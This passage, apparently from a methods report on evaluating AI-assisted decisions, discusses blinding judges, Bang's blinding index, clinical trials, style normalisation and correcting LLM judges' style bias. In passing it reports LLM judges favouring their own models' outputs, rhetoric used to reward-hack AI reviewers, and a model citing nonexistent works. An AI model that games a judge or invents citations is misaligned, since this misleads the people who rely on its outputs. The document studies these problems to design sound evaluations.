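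Much of the conflict comes from how researchers make the comparison. Comparing different trials is easy on a large scale, but a team that blinds its assessors probably takes more care in other respects too. For instance, it may use allocation concealment, which keeps the staff who enrol patients from foreseeing who will get the treatment. Page and colleagues found that trials without adequate concealment also report larger benefits, with a ratio of 0.90, so researchers who compare trials can mistake the effect of poor concealment for the effect of unblinded assessors. Most researchers reduce this problem by comparing only trials from the same meta-analysis, which address roughly the same medical question, but those trials can still differ in how well their teams ran them. In Pitre's review, the exaggeration vanished in the adjusted estimate, although that estimate comes from one study and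 the reviewers rate its certainty as very low. MetaBLIND also compared different trials.

Comparisons within a single trial deserve more weight because both assessors judge the same patients after the same treatment, so the quality of the enrolment can't explain why they disagree. On the whole, these comparisons suggest that unblinded assessors do exaggerate. However, the central reviewers in the cancer trials were outsiders as well as being blinded in most cases, so blinding may not be the only reason for the disagreements. In 42 of the 114 reports, it was unclear whether the central reviewers were blinded. Of 149 reports in which both kinds of reviewer had assessed progression, only 92 gave both results, so some disagreements may have gone unreported.

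The size of the effect may depend on how much room the assessor has for judgement. Cancer reviewers measure tumours on scans against fixed criteria, and their two results are the closest to 1 among the within-trial figures. However, Pitre's team found about the same exaggeration for subjective outcomes as for all outcomes together, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, blinding in the warehouse study would matter most for marks out of ten and hardly at all for the choice of lease, because anyone comparing that choice with the key would score it the same way.

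Drug trials are a weaker guide to the direction of the error. Doctors who run a drug trial mostly hope that the drug works, but a judge of AI-assisted decisions may be an enthusiast or a sceptic about AI. The LLM judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments favoured stories with a human's name on them. An unblinded comparison of decisions made with and without an assistant could therefore err in either direction.

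### Asking the judge to guess

To find out whether the blinding held, researchers ask the judge which arm each case came from, and let her answer "unsure". They then compute Bang's blinding index separately for each arm:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, "unsure" included

An index of 1 means that every guess was right, −1 that every guess was wrong, and 0 that the judge was guessing at random or always unsure. Values between −0.2 and 0.2 conventionally count as good blinding. If the judge recognises the source in a share k of an arm's cases and either guesses at random or says she is unsure in the rest, the index equals k, because the random guesses are right as often as wrong and cancel out.

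Each arm needs a separate figure because some judges give the same answer for every case. A judge who always says "AI" scores 1 in the AI arm and −1 in the other, without recognising which arm any case came from.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used the index in a study of 3,495 ultrasound recordings of the heart. For each recording, either an AI model or a sonographer (the specialist who normally makes the scan) traced the heart's main pumping chamber to estimate how much blood it ejects per beat. One of ten cardiologists then reviewed the tracing, corrected it if necessary, and set the final value. The cardiologist therefore both made the AI-assisted decision and judged the initial estimate, and was blinded in both roles. The main measure was how often the final value differed substantially from the initial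 estimate, which happened for 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

After each recording the cardiologists guessed who had made the first estimate. They were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and unsure 1,520 times.

| | First estimate by AI | First estimate by sonographer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 557 | 573 |
| Incorrect guesses | 427 | 418 |
| Unsure | 756 | 764 |
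| All answers | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Bang's index | (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.075 | (573 − 418) / 1,755 = 0.088 |

The order of the two values here matches the counts in the paper's table, although the paper's text assigns them to the opposite arms. Either way, the cardiologists seem to have recognised the source in about 8% of cases.

To get that result, the researchers showed the cardiologists the model's tracing for only a single heartbeat, because the model could trace the chamber in every frame of the video and busy sonographers don't. They also matched the share of recordings traced from one camera angle and from two. As a result, the cardiologists received less from the AI than it could have provided. A study that scores decision records can avoid this limitation, because the managers can use the assistant in full and the evaluators need to disguise only what reaches the judge.

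*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial on brain scans of newborns. Three senior radiologists received material for 1,519 cases, prepared either by an AI system or by a junior radiologist, and guessed the source before making their own diagnosis. They were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times. The paper gives a blinding index of 0.007 for the AI arm and −0.031 for the junior radiologist arm. Together, those figures would mean more wrong guesses than right ones, which contradicts the counts, so the second should almost certainly be +0.031. With either sign, the blinding was better than in the heart trial.

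The newborn trial also shows that a blinded verdict on the first opinion can be a poor guide to the quality of the final decision. The senior radiologists overturned 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior doctors'. Yet their final diagnoses matched the reference standard in 97.5% of the AI cases and 97.9% of the junior doctors' cases. The AI's better first opinions saved them a couple of seconds per case but didn't make the final diagnoses more accurate.

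Hiding the source does not guarantee blinding. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven experienced reviewers rated 192 research documents without being told where they came from. Half were proposals by AI agents and half were based on papers that people published in 2026. Each document got two reviews, and the reviewers also guessed whether it was AI-generated. They guessed correctly in 166 of the 192 reviews of AI proposals (86%). The index for the AI arm is therefore at least (166 − 26) / 192 = 0.73, which assumes that the other 26 answers were all wrong rather than "unsure". Reviewers mistook the human papers for AI work less than half as often, in 39% of reviews, which puts the index for that arm at 0.22 at most.

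### When a good guess reflects good decisions

The index can be high even when the blinding was done well. If an assistant helps, its users make better decisions, so a judge who sees a sound decision may correctly guess that it came from the assistant. In the warehouse study, a judge who expects the headings assistant to be better could guess "headings" whenever she sees lease A. If 70% of the managers in that arm and 40% in the other chose A, she would be right 65% of the time without noticing any feature of style, and the index would be 0.4 in the headings arm and 0.2 in the other.

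This objection could apply to *IdeaTaste*, where the AI proposals received lower ratings than the papers on every measure of quality, and reviewers may have recognised them because they were worse. But the results for the six language models that wrote the proposals suggest that poor quality was not the main explanation. If it had been, the best proposals should have been much harder to identify than the worst. Llama 4 Scout's proposals had by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, yet reviewers identified them as AI work least often (81%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but reviewers still identified them in 88% of reviews. Each model accounts for only 32 reviews, so the small differences between models mean little.

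A further question is whether the recognition changed the ratings. Suppose that believing a document to be AI-generated shifts a reviewer's score by c points, and that nothing else about the belief matters. The leak is then

leak = c × (share believed to be AI in the AI arm − share believed to be AI in the other arm)

For the research proposals, the bracket is 0.86 − 0.39 = 0.47. The AI proposals scored about 11 points lower than the papers on overall rating, so prejudice could explain the whole gap only if the belief lowered a document's score by 23 points out of 100. The penalty would have to be 9 points to explain the 4-point gap on presentation, and 43 points to explain the 20-point gap on expected success. Prejudice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap on success, though it could explain the one on presentation. For the heart trial, the bracket is only 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08, so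 even a strong prejudice would have changed the result very little.

He and colleagues also report how much the cardiologists corrected the first estimate depending on whom they believed had made it. In the AI arm, the average correction was 3.6 points when they thought the AI had made the estimate and 3.4 when they thought a sonographer had. In the sonographer arm, the figures were 3.8 and 4.0. Cardiologists who believed the estimate was the AI's therefore corrected slightly more in the AI arm and slightly less in the sonographer arm, so they don't appear to have favoured the AI. The AI's advantage was greatest when the cardiologists were unsure who had made the estimate, with an average correction of 1.9 points in the AI arm and 3.6 in the sonographer arm. The cardiologists guessed after making their corrections, and having to redraw a tracing may have prompted some of the guesses, so these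 comparisons are only suggestive.

Asking the judge to guess the arm before she scores the case, as in the newborn trial, prevents her from basing the guess on her score, but it also makes her think about the source just before she judges. Evaluators who worry about that can ask a second group of judges, who don't score anything, to guess instead.

### Equal scores with and without blinding

Blinding seemed to make no difference to how physicians rated AI answers in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026). Five physicians at an Israeli hospital first put 25 dilemmas from their own practice to three AI systems, knowing which was which, and rated the 75 answers on a five-point scale. Later they submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The median rating for the AI answers was 4.0 both times (p = 0.90).

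The two stages differed in more than the blinding. In the first, the physicians questioned the systems themselves, asking up to ten questions per dilemma and stopping when they were satisfied. In the second, trained researchers asked the questions and put every answer into a similar layout, length and style. The dilemmas were also different. The difference between the two ratings therefore mixes the effect of blinding with differences in quality and style. These effects could cancel out, so a total difference of zero doesn't show that c is zero or that blinding is unnecessary.

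There is some reason to suspect that the physicians marked down the answers they had obtained themselves because they knew these came from an AI. An independent researcher checked the cited literature and found 99% of the sources relevant in those answers, compared with 86% in the blinded stage. If relevant sources make a better answer, the first set had an advantage that the ratings didn't reflect. But the physicians may instead not have been sensitive to this aspect of quality.

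The second explanation has more support. Ratings barely correlated with citation quality in either stage, and the physicians were no less satisfied with GPT-o1, although 65% of its citations referred to works that don't exist. Blinding can stop a judge from adding points for the wrong reason, but it won't make her check sources if she doesn't check them when she knows who the author is.

The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if ratings varied widely, and about a quarter of a point if ratings varied little. They don't report asking the physicians to guess the source. A clean test would show each answer, all in the same format, to some judges with its source and to others without.

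### Do blind scores predict better?

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran that kind of test on people instead of chatbots. The 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a conference on computational neuroscience, received 657 submissions, each with a two-page summary. Uchida randomly assigned every submission to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. The 245 reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10, and the conference used all the scores to decide which submissions to accept. Since both pairs read the same summary, any systematic difference between their scores came from the names.

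Reviewers who saw the names gave submissions from established researchers an average score of 6.26 and those from students 5.73. Without names, the averages were 5.92 and 5.74. Hiding the names removed two thirds of the gap, almost entirely by lowering the established researchers' scores, so that part of the gap did not come from the content of the summaries.

Five years later, Uchida checked the papers' publication and citation records. The blind and non-blind scores predicted success about equally well. The blind scores might have predicted it better if the names had distorted the reviewers' judgement, or worse if the names had carried useful information about the authors. A paper that ranked ten percentile points higher in either set of scores ranked on average 2.6 points higher in citations. For publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the figures were 2.2 points for the blind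 scores and 1.8 for the non-blind scores, too close to tell apart. The papers that blind review would have accepted were about as good as those that non-blind review would have accepted, and Uchida could generally rule out a loss of more than five citations per paper.

So blinding changed who scored well without making the scores more accurate. Citations are an imperfect measure, and if later readers also favour established names, the blind scores were more accurate than they look. But the result also fits the model, in which removing c leaves a unchanged. Reviewers saw only two pages, and the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.23. Most of the variation in scores was noise, which blinding does not remove.

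Evaluators of AI assistants should hide which arm a case came from, because a judge who can't tell whether a lease was well chosen may rely on the assistant's reputation, which the study is supposed to check. A conference might reasonably let reviewers see authors' names, since an author's record is a hint about the quality of unfinished work.

Uchida's reviewers could also have identified some authors by searching for the paper online or recognising the topic. The blind reviewers had the option of guessing the author's name, and most who tried were wrong. The effects persisted when Uchida dropped the reviews with a correct guess and when the analysis covered only the 83% of submissions that were not online at the time.

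### Blinding a language model

An LLM judge can infer the arm from anything in its prompt. Evaluators have to remove the assistant's name from the file name, the instructions and the text itself, where a chatbot may mention its maker or a manager may write "Claude suggested B". Telling the judge to ignore the names is not enough, since some of Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models favoured famous names despite that instruction. Each case should also go to the judge in a fresh session, because a model that has just read fifty cases could pick up a pattern from them.

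Testing whether the arms' names affect the scores is much easier with an LLM judge than with a human one. A person who has scored a record will remember it, which is why Uchida needed separate reviewers for the two versions. A model in a new session has no memory of the first reading, so evaluators can submit the same record with the label "headings assistant", with the label "plain assistant" and with no label. Because only the label changes, the difference between the two labelled scores measures how the judge responds to the names. If it is close to zero, a name missed during cleaning will do little harm.

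Asking the model to guess the arm is less informative. Li and colleagues' judges favoured their own "students" without recognising them, so their guesses would have given a Bang's index near zero, as would the guesses of the judge in the thought experiment.

A better check is to test with a simple classifier whether the text contains enough information to separate the arms. With 200 decision records from the warehouse study, the evaluators would train a program on 160 of them, with the arms revealed, and let it predict the arm of the other 40. They would do this five times, holding back a different 40 each time, so that the program predicts every record once. Guessing would get about half right, though with 200 records luck alone can easily produce an accuracy of up to about 57%. An accuracy of 65%, or 130 right and 70 wrong, corresponds to (130 − 70) / 200 = 0.30 on the scale of Bang's index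 for the two arms together.

The objection about quality also applies here. If 70% of the managers in one arm and 40% in the other chose lease A, a classifier that looked only at the choice would also reach 65%, and this would be a sign of better decisions rather than of leakage. The evaluators can avoid this problem by running the classifier only on managers who signed the same lease. If it still beats chance, it must be using something else, such as the reasons the managers gave or how they worded them.

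The evaluators can tell which of the two it is by checking which words the classifier relies on. If it relies on "key trade-off", managers who used the headings assistant may have picked up the phrase and written it in their records, and rewriting all the records in one voice would also improve the blinding. If it relies on "roof", one assistant may have made more managers aware of the repairs, and the evaluators should leave the word in.

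A classifier that beats chance shows only that the arms are distinguishable, since the judge may ignore the differences it finds. Failing to beat chance is reassuring only if the classifier can detect what the judge would. A classifier that counts words will miss a difference in the order of the arguments, so it makes sense to also try a language model, preferably the one that does the judging.

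## Stripping style, and adjusting for what remains

If a classifier can tell the arms apart by a phrase such as "key trade-off", evaluators can remove the phrase before the judge reads the text. They can edit lightly, by removing bold formatting, or heavily, by keeping only the decision and the reasons for it. Heavier editing removes more style but is more likely to change what the manager or the assistant meant. Some style usually remains, and evaluators can then try to reduce its effect through the judge's instructions or correct for it statistically.

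### Markup and length

A short program can delete the symbols for headings, bullet points and bold type. It treats both arms alike and adds no content. Soumik recommends normalising the formatting whenever an LLM judge compares models. But the program doesn't change the words or their order, so paragraphs from the assistant that uses headings still begin with "Options" and "Risks".

Even this light treatment can destroy information in the layout. Suppose the assistant prints a table comparing the rent, repairs and total cost of three leases. Without the grid, the table becomes a string of nine numbers, and the judge can't tell which lease has the large repair bill. Turning each row into a sentence avoids the problem. As a check, one person can answer ten factual questions from the original text while another answers them from the stripped text. If the second person makes more mistakes, the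 program has removed content as well as style.

Length needs a separate rule, because deleting symbols barely changes it. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested IdeaSpark, a tool that helps a language model propose research ideas. The study compared Claude Opus 4.8 using IdeaSpark with the same model using a generic tool, the same model using no tool, and GPT-5.5 using no tool. Each of the four wrote one idea for each of 100 research problems, and an LLM judge ranked the four ideas for each problem without knowing their sources. Before the judging, the researchers converted every idea into a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method section of 449 to 866 words, with both ranges taken from published conference papers.

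A length band limits the difference between arms but doesn't remove it. The longest method section this band allows is nearly twice as long as the shortest, so one arm could average 850 words and another 450. Evaluators should compare the average length of each arm within the band. Editors also have to trim long texts, which can remove a decisive fact, and pad short ones with filler, which some LLM judges reward and others penalise. For short decision records, setting only a maximum length avoids padding, and listing the facts cut from each arm shows whether one lost more than the other.

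### A shared template

A template puts every case under the same headings in the same order. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used one to compare ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from a language model. Every proposal had to contain a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, examples of test cases and a fallback plan. Without such a template, an author who described more of the implementation could look more competent than one with an equally good idea. The proposals still differed in length, with the AI ideas averaging 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

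A form also changes what people think about. A researcher who has to fill in "fallback plan" may invent one on the spot. If the warehouse record has a line for "main risk", a manager with the plain assistant may go back to the dossier, notice the repair bill and switch to a better lease. The form would then have helped him in the same way the headings assistant helps its users, and the difference between the arms would shrink. Managers should therefore commit to a lease before they see the form. Evaluators can check for the effect by giving the form to a random half of the managers and asking the rest only to tick a lease.

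The choice of template can favour one arm as well. IdeaSpark's own output has a title, a motivation and a method, the same three sections that Zhao and colleagues imposed on every source. They also required every method section to contain equations with explanations, so that the judge would not reward one source for looking more technical. But writing the equations may make a vague idea more precise.

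A line that only one arm fills in causes a different problem. IdeaSpark was the only source in the comparison that flagged design choices it couldn't settle without guessing and left them to the author. In a pilot with five research problems, the flags lowered IdeaSpark by about one place in the ranking, putting it behind Opus 4.8 without a tool. Removing the flags restored its lead. Zhao and colleagues call the drop an "honesty tax" and removed the flags from the main comparison, in which IdeaSpark came first on 88 of the 100 problems.

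Five problems are too few to say how large the penalty is, and the winning system's own developers decided to remove its flags. There is a good argument for removing them, since the other proposals presumably had unsettled choices too and didn't mention them. But an unsettled choice is a real gap that a reader would want to know about. The warehouse evaluators could keep this information and still treat the arms equally by adding a compulsory line, "What I have not checked", to every record. A manager who writes "the roof survey" would then be compared with managers who had to answer the same question, though some might answer it less honestly.

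### Rewriting everything with a model

A template doesn't remove differences in the authors' writing styles. Si and colleagues worried that people might write more informally and engagingly than the model, so they added a "style normalisation module". In this step, a language model converted every completed proposal, human or AI, into the same writing and formatting style, with instructions not to change the content. The reviewers saw only the converted versions.

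In a small test, experts who tried to tell the converted AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is encouraging, but the test was too small to rule out much. If the experts had made 20 guesses, for example, a 50% result would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A judge can also respond to traces of style without recognising the source. In the experiments on preference leakage, rewriting removed only part of the favouritism.

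Si's team recognised that the model might change the ideas, so the first author compared each human proposal with its original to make sure that nothing was missing. This is the right kind of check, but as described it covers only the human proposals and only losses. A proposal would pass even if the model had added a control experiment that the original lacked. After this check, 79 reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, 5.64 against 4.84 out of ten. The reviewers judged only written proposals, and the team planned to test the result by having researchers carry the ideas out.

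Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, measured how often rewriting changes content. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite 600 research ideas in various styles, and two people compared 240 of the rewritten versions with the originals. The scientific substance was intact in 92.5% of the pairs. The rate was highest for plain paraphrases (97.5%) and lowest for versions full of hype (87.5%). Rewrites that stripped an idea of its rhetoric, the closest match to a normaliser, kept the substance in 38 of 40 cases.

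At that rate, a normaliser would alter about 10 of the 200 warehouse records. If each alteration raised a record's score by two points and all ten were in the same arm of 100 managers, they would add 10 × 2 / 100 = 0.2 points to that arm's average. That error is small next to a style effect of one point, but it could matter if the assistants were nearly equal.

Both arms must also go through the same rewriter. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked two models to improve the presentation of 120 research papers without changing the science, then had five LLM judges review the results. With the same instructions, Opus 4.8's rewrites raised the average score by 0.38 points and GPT-5.5's raised it by 0.03. Rewriting each arm with a different model could therefore create a gap of about a third of a point between them.

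### Extracting the decision record

The heaviest treatment discards the conversation and keeps only a decision record. Suppose a manager tells the headings assistant that lease B has the lowest rent and asks whether there is any reason not to take it. The reply is 220 words long. Under "Options", it lists the three leases again. Under "Trade-offs", it mentions that the tenant of B must replace the loading doors in the second year, for about 45 thousand euros. Under "Risks", it adds that C needs a new roof and that unexpected costs may arise with any lease. It ends by praising the manager's careful approach. He replies: "Missed the doors. That makes A cheaper. Going with A, fairly sure." After extraction, the judge sees only this:

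| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Lease A |
| Facts relied on | The tenant of B pays for new loading doors, about 45 thousand euros, which makes A cheaper |
| Confidence | Fairly sure (no figure given) |

The record no longer contains the headings, the praise or the empty remark about unexpected costs. It also omits C's roof, because the manager never mentioned it. An extractor that collected facts from the whole exchange would have included the roof as something he knew, although people often fail to take in what a chatbot tells them. But he may have read about the roof and ruled out C without saying so, and then the record understates what he knew. It is better to have managers write their own records, as the physicians did in Goh and colleagues' trial, and to use extraction only when the transcripts are all that is left.

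Extraction can also move judge leakage to an earlier stage. The person or model that extracts the record reads the full transcript and can be impressed by it. If clear headings make facts easier to find, the extractor will find more of them in the headings arm, and the judge will see fuller records from that arm. Showing the extractor only the manager's messages prevents most of this, although a short reply such as "yes, that one" makes no sense without the question. Evaluators can have two people extract the same 30 cases separately, require them to support every entry with a sentence from the manager, and compare how often they disagree in each arm.

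### When style carries content

Removing style is safe only if it doesn't bear on the decision, and some features that look like style do. Hedges are the most common example. "It may be worth consulting a professional" is filler, but "the doors may last another year, since the survey is from 2019" shows the reader how far to trust an estimate. A normaliser that deletes both hedges turns a doubtful figure into a fact, while keeping both exposes the manager to a judge who dislikes caution. In Li and colleagues' experiment, versions with more cautious claims scored 0.35 points lower than the originals on a ten-point scale, and versions with bolder claims scored 0.19 points higher.

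The rewriters in that experiment had to preserve the methods, results and findings, but not the exact meaning of each sentence. A more cautiously worded paper may actually claim less, so some of the lower scores may be fair. For decision records, the safest approach is to move real uncertainty into a separate field and state its cause, as in "45 thousand euros for the doors, based on a 2019 survey". The normaliser can then delete the remaining hedges.

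The order of the facts can also show how much each one mattered. A manager who writes "doors, rent, parking" may mean that the doors settled the matter and parking hardly counted. If the normaliser sorts the facts alphabetically, the judge can't see this, but if it keeps the order, the judge may recognise the headings assistant, which always presents its points in the same order. A separate field for the deciding fact records what mattered most, and the normaliser can shuffle the rest. It is better to ask the manager for the deciding fact than to infer it from the order, which may not reflect his priorities if he copied the list from the assistant.

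The most serious problem is a rewriter that repairs bad reasoning. If a manager chose C "because the rent is low", a capable model may turn this into "C has a low rent, although its repair costs should be considered", which credits the manager with a consideration he overlooked. Such repairs help the weaker arm most, because it has more to repair. If a careful judge would score the reasoning in the two arms 7 and 5 out of 10, and the rewriter raises every record's score halfway to 10, the scores become 8.5 and 7.5. This halves the real difference, and no one can detect the change from the rewritten records.

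Comparing scores before and after rewriting is not enough to detect repairs. In Li and colleagues' data, papers that a judge had first scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average when a rewrite put more emphasis on the evidence, while papers that had scored 8 or more lost 0.19. Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation than repair, because papers with a very low first score were often unlucky and would have scored higher the second time even without a rewrite. When the researchers grouped the papers by human reviewers' ratings instead, weak papers didn't gain consistently more than strong ones.

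The evaluators can test directly whether the rewriter corrects mistakes by writing ten records, each with a known mistake, such as a total that leaves out the repairs, and counting how many mistakes remain after the rewriting. They can make corrections less likely by withholding the dossier from the rewriter, which then has fewer facts to add.

### Two checks for the whole pipeline

Whatever the treatment, evaluators need to know whether the whole process, from the raw text to the final score, ignores style and still responds to quality. Let S(d, s) be the score that decision d receives when someone presents it in style s. If d′ is a worse decision than d, the process should meet two conditions:

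S(d, style 1) − S(d, style 2) ≈ 0

S(d, style 1) − S(d′, style 1) > 0

For the first check, the evaluators write the same lease A record twice, once in plain sentences and once in the vocabulary of the headings assistant. For the second, they keep the plain style but change the decision to B and revise the reason to match. They send all the versions through cleaning, rewriting and judging, and repeat this for perhaps 50 records. If the score differences have a standard deviation of one point, the average over 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.14, small enough to detect a style effect of about 0.3 points.

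The two results can also be compared in euros. If the headings vocabulary adds 0.4 points and choosing B instead of A lowers the score by 0.5, the change of vocabulary affects the score as much as 0.4 / 0.5 × 30 = 24 thousand euros of expected cost. That would be unacceptable in a study meant to find out which assistant saves the charity money.

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark around both checks, called SciStyleBench. Each of their 600 research ideas comes in 15 versions. Some change only the style, for example by adding hype or false confidence. Others change the substance by adding useful information, removing the supporting detail or introducing a logical flaw. Three measures summarise how a judge responds:

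- The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a neutral paraphrase. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the idea with the better substance gets the higher score. Higher is better.
- The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the same share for pairs in which the better idea is plain and the worse one has persuasive packaging. Higher is better.

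The paper's formula for the SBI first subtracts the score of a plain version from both scores, but that term cancels out. The SBI averages the sizes of the changes in five scores, including novelty and clarity, whether they are increases or decreases. A style that raises the novelty score by one point and lowers the clarity score by one point therefore has an SBI of 2 / 5 = 0.4, although the average score hasn't changed. Random changes in the judge's scores also raise the SBI. Some of the changes are fair, since a long-winded idea is less clear, and style affected clarity most. The other two measures count ties as failures.

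| What the judge received | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea alone | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| The idea and a request to consider the influence of style first | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| The idea and notes on its style by a language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| The idea and notes on its style by a specially trained model | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

(Averages over four general-purpose judges, each tested without background literature, with general literature and with literature on the specific idea. The SRR of 0.560 is calculated from the paper's individual results.)

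The specially trained model, SciStyleExtractor, identifies an idea's style without rewriting it, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and lists what the judge should not reward. With these notes, the judges recognised the better idea far more often, but they did not become much less sensitive to style. The SBI fell for the two smallest judges, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but rose for Qwen3.5-27B (from 0.28 to 0.51) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.37 to 0.49). The extractor also learned from the same kinds of rewrites that the benchmark uses, so it may do worse on naturally occurring styles.

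OpenReviewer, a model trained to write scientific reviews, shows why a pipeline needs both checks. When it received general background literature, its SBI was only 0.078, an excellent result on that measure, but its SRR and AWR were both zero because it gave nearly the same score to everything. A normaliser that removes too much will have the same effect, since the judge can't mark down a bad reason that is no longer in the record.

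### Telling the judge to ignore style

Changing the instructions takes less work than changing the texts, and it can improve a judge in some respects. Soumik tested several strategies on 400 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already stated a preference. The most successful was the combination of step-by-step reasoning and a rubric that had made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favour filler. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human preferences rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

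The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people but did not reduce its preference for markdown, which went from +0.68 to +0.73 on pairs that differed only in formatting. Step-by-step reasoning without the rubric raised agreement less, to 65.2%, but lowered the preference to +0.49, which is still large. The combined strategy could also reduce accuracy on harder material. Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5% on pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive. Evaluators who choose a prompt by how well the judge agrees with people may therefore choose one that does not reduce the leak.

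These prompts asked for better reasoning in general. Li and colleagues tested a more specific one, a strict prompt that told the judge to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the judges less sensitive to rhetoric. Under the standard prompt, papers that emphasised their evidence scored 0.46 points higher than papers that played it down, and under the strict prompt they scored 0.72 points higher. The difference between broad and narrow statements of a paper's scope barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.43. The effects varied between judges and rewriters, so the strict prompt didn't clearly increase sensitivity to rhetoric either.

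In the model of judge leakage, the strict prompt subtracted a constant from every score and left b, the response to style, mostly unchanged. A constant cancels out when evaluators compare two arms. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a fall in scores whether adding a warning about style has changed the gap between the arms, and may mistake the fall for a sign that the judge has become more careful.

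Other work on peer review has found similar results. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which shares its main title with Wu and Aji's earlier paper, had LLM judges review papers rewritten in different linguistic styles. In preliminary tests, changing the review prompt did not change the direction or statistical significance of any style effect. In SciStyleBench, asking judges to think about style first also helped little on average, and it made all three measures worse for Qwen3.5-4B. An instruction to ignore style takes little effort to add, so evaluators may as well include it, but they shouldn't rely on it without running the two checks.

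### Correcting the scores afterwards

If the judge still responds to style, evaluators can estimate the effect and subtract it. For judges who compare two answers, the usual equation is

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ × Δstyle)

where βA and βB are the strengths of the two assistants, Δstyle is how much more of some feature A's answer has, and γ is the judge's response to that feature. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. If βA − βB = 0.4, γ = 0.3 and Δstyle = 2, then A wins σ(1.0) = 73% of the comparisons. Setting Δstyle to zero gives σ(0.4) = 60%, an estimate of how often A would win if the two answers had the same style.

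The method comes from the leaderboards of 2024. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the Chatbot Arena rankings for both length and markup. Leaderboards suit this method because they compare many models whose answers vary in style from one question to the next. The warehouse study has only two assistants. If every transcript in the headings arm sits exactly two steps higher on the scale of visible structure, we can estimate only the sum (βA − βB) + 2γ. A sum of 1.0 could mean a better assistant and an impartial judge (βA − βB = 1.0, γ = 0) or two equal assistants and a biased judge (βA − βB = 0, γ = 0.5), and more data of this kind would not distinguish the two cases.

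Even when style varies enough, the correction can remove a real advantage. Suppose assistant A's answers are 200 words longer than B's on average, and every 100 extra words contain one extra relevant fact. The judge likes length for its own sake, so every 100 extra words add 0.2 to the sum inside σ. She also rightly values relevant facts, so each extra fact adds 0.3.

| Comparison | Sum inside σ | A's win rate |
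|---|---|---|
| As the judge scored it | 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Without the taste for length, but with the extra facts | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 65% |
| After the regression has adjusted for length | 0 | 50% |

Because the regression has no separate measure of facts, it estimates γ at 0.5 per 100 words and attributes A's whole lead to length. The raw win rate was 8 points too high, but the corrected one is 15 points too low, so the evaluators would have been better off without the correction.

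They can avoid the error by estimating γ from texts that differ only in style. In the first of the two checks, they might lengthen some of B's answers with filler and find that 100 extra words add 0.2. Using this estimate instead of the regression's gives 1.0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, and the correct win rate of 65%. The filler has to resemble the extra words in the real answers, because a judge who ignores clumsy padding may still reward fluent elaboration. Alternatively, they can add the number of facts to the equation, but this works only if some long answers have few facts and some short ones have many.

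A newer approach corrects the judge's stated confidence instead of the ranking. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a group of comparisons in which that confidence is systematically wrong. Suppose an LLM judge is 80% confident, on average, that the longer of two answers is better, but people prefer the longer one in only 65% of those cases. The judge is overconfident by 15 points, so the method lowers its confidence. It corrects many groups at once, including some that nobody has named, as long as the pattern of errors shows up in the data it uses about each comparison. Naming a group, such as "the first answer is longer", gives a stronger guarantee. In tests on five datasets, the method reduced the biases and made the judge more accurate at predicting human preferences.

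Human preferences are a doubtful target for AI-assisted decisions because people also favor some styles, and a judge that matched their preferences perfectly would favor the same ones. But the method needs only a set of comparisons with known answers, which don't have to be human votes. The warehouse evaluators know which lease is cheapest, so they could correct the judge against the expected costs. They could then use the corrected judge on decisions without an answer key, assuming it makes the same kinds of mistakes there.

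## Counting the decision-relevant facts that were surfaced

Most of these treatments and corrections are needed because the judge gives an overall rating, which leaves a lot of room for taste. Headings and a confident tone can do little to change the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a manager knew that the tenant of warehouse B pays for new loading doors. Evaluators can ask this kind of question about every fact that bears on the decision and add up the answers.

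### What counts as surfaced

A surfaced fact is one that experts listed in advance as relevant to the decision and that the person knew when deciding. The source doesn't matter, so a manager who read about the doors in the dossier gets the same credit as one who heard about them from the assistant.

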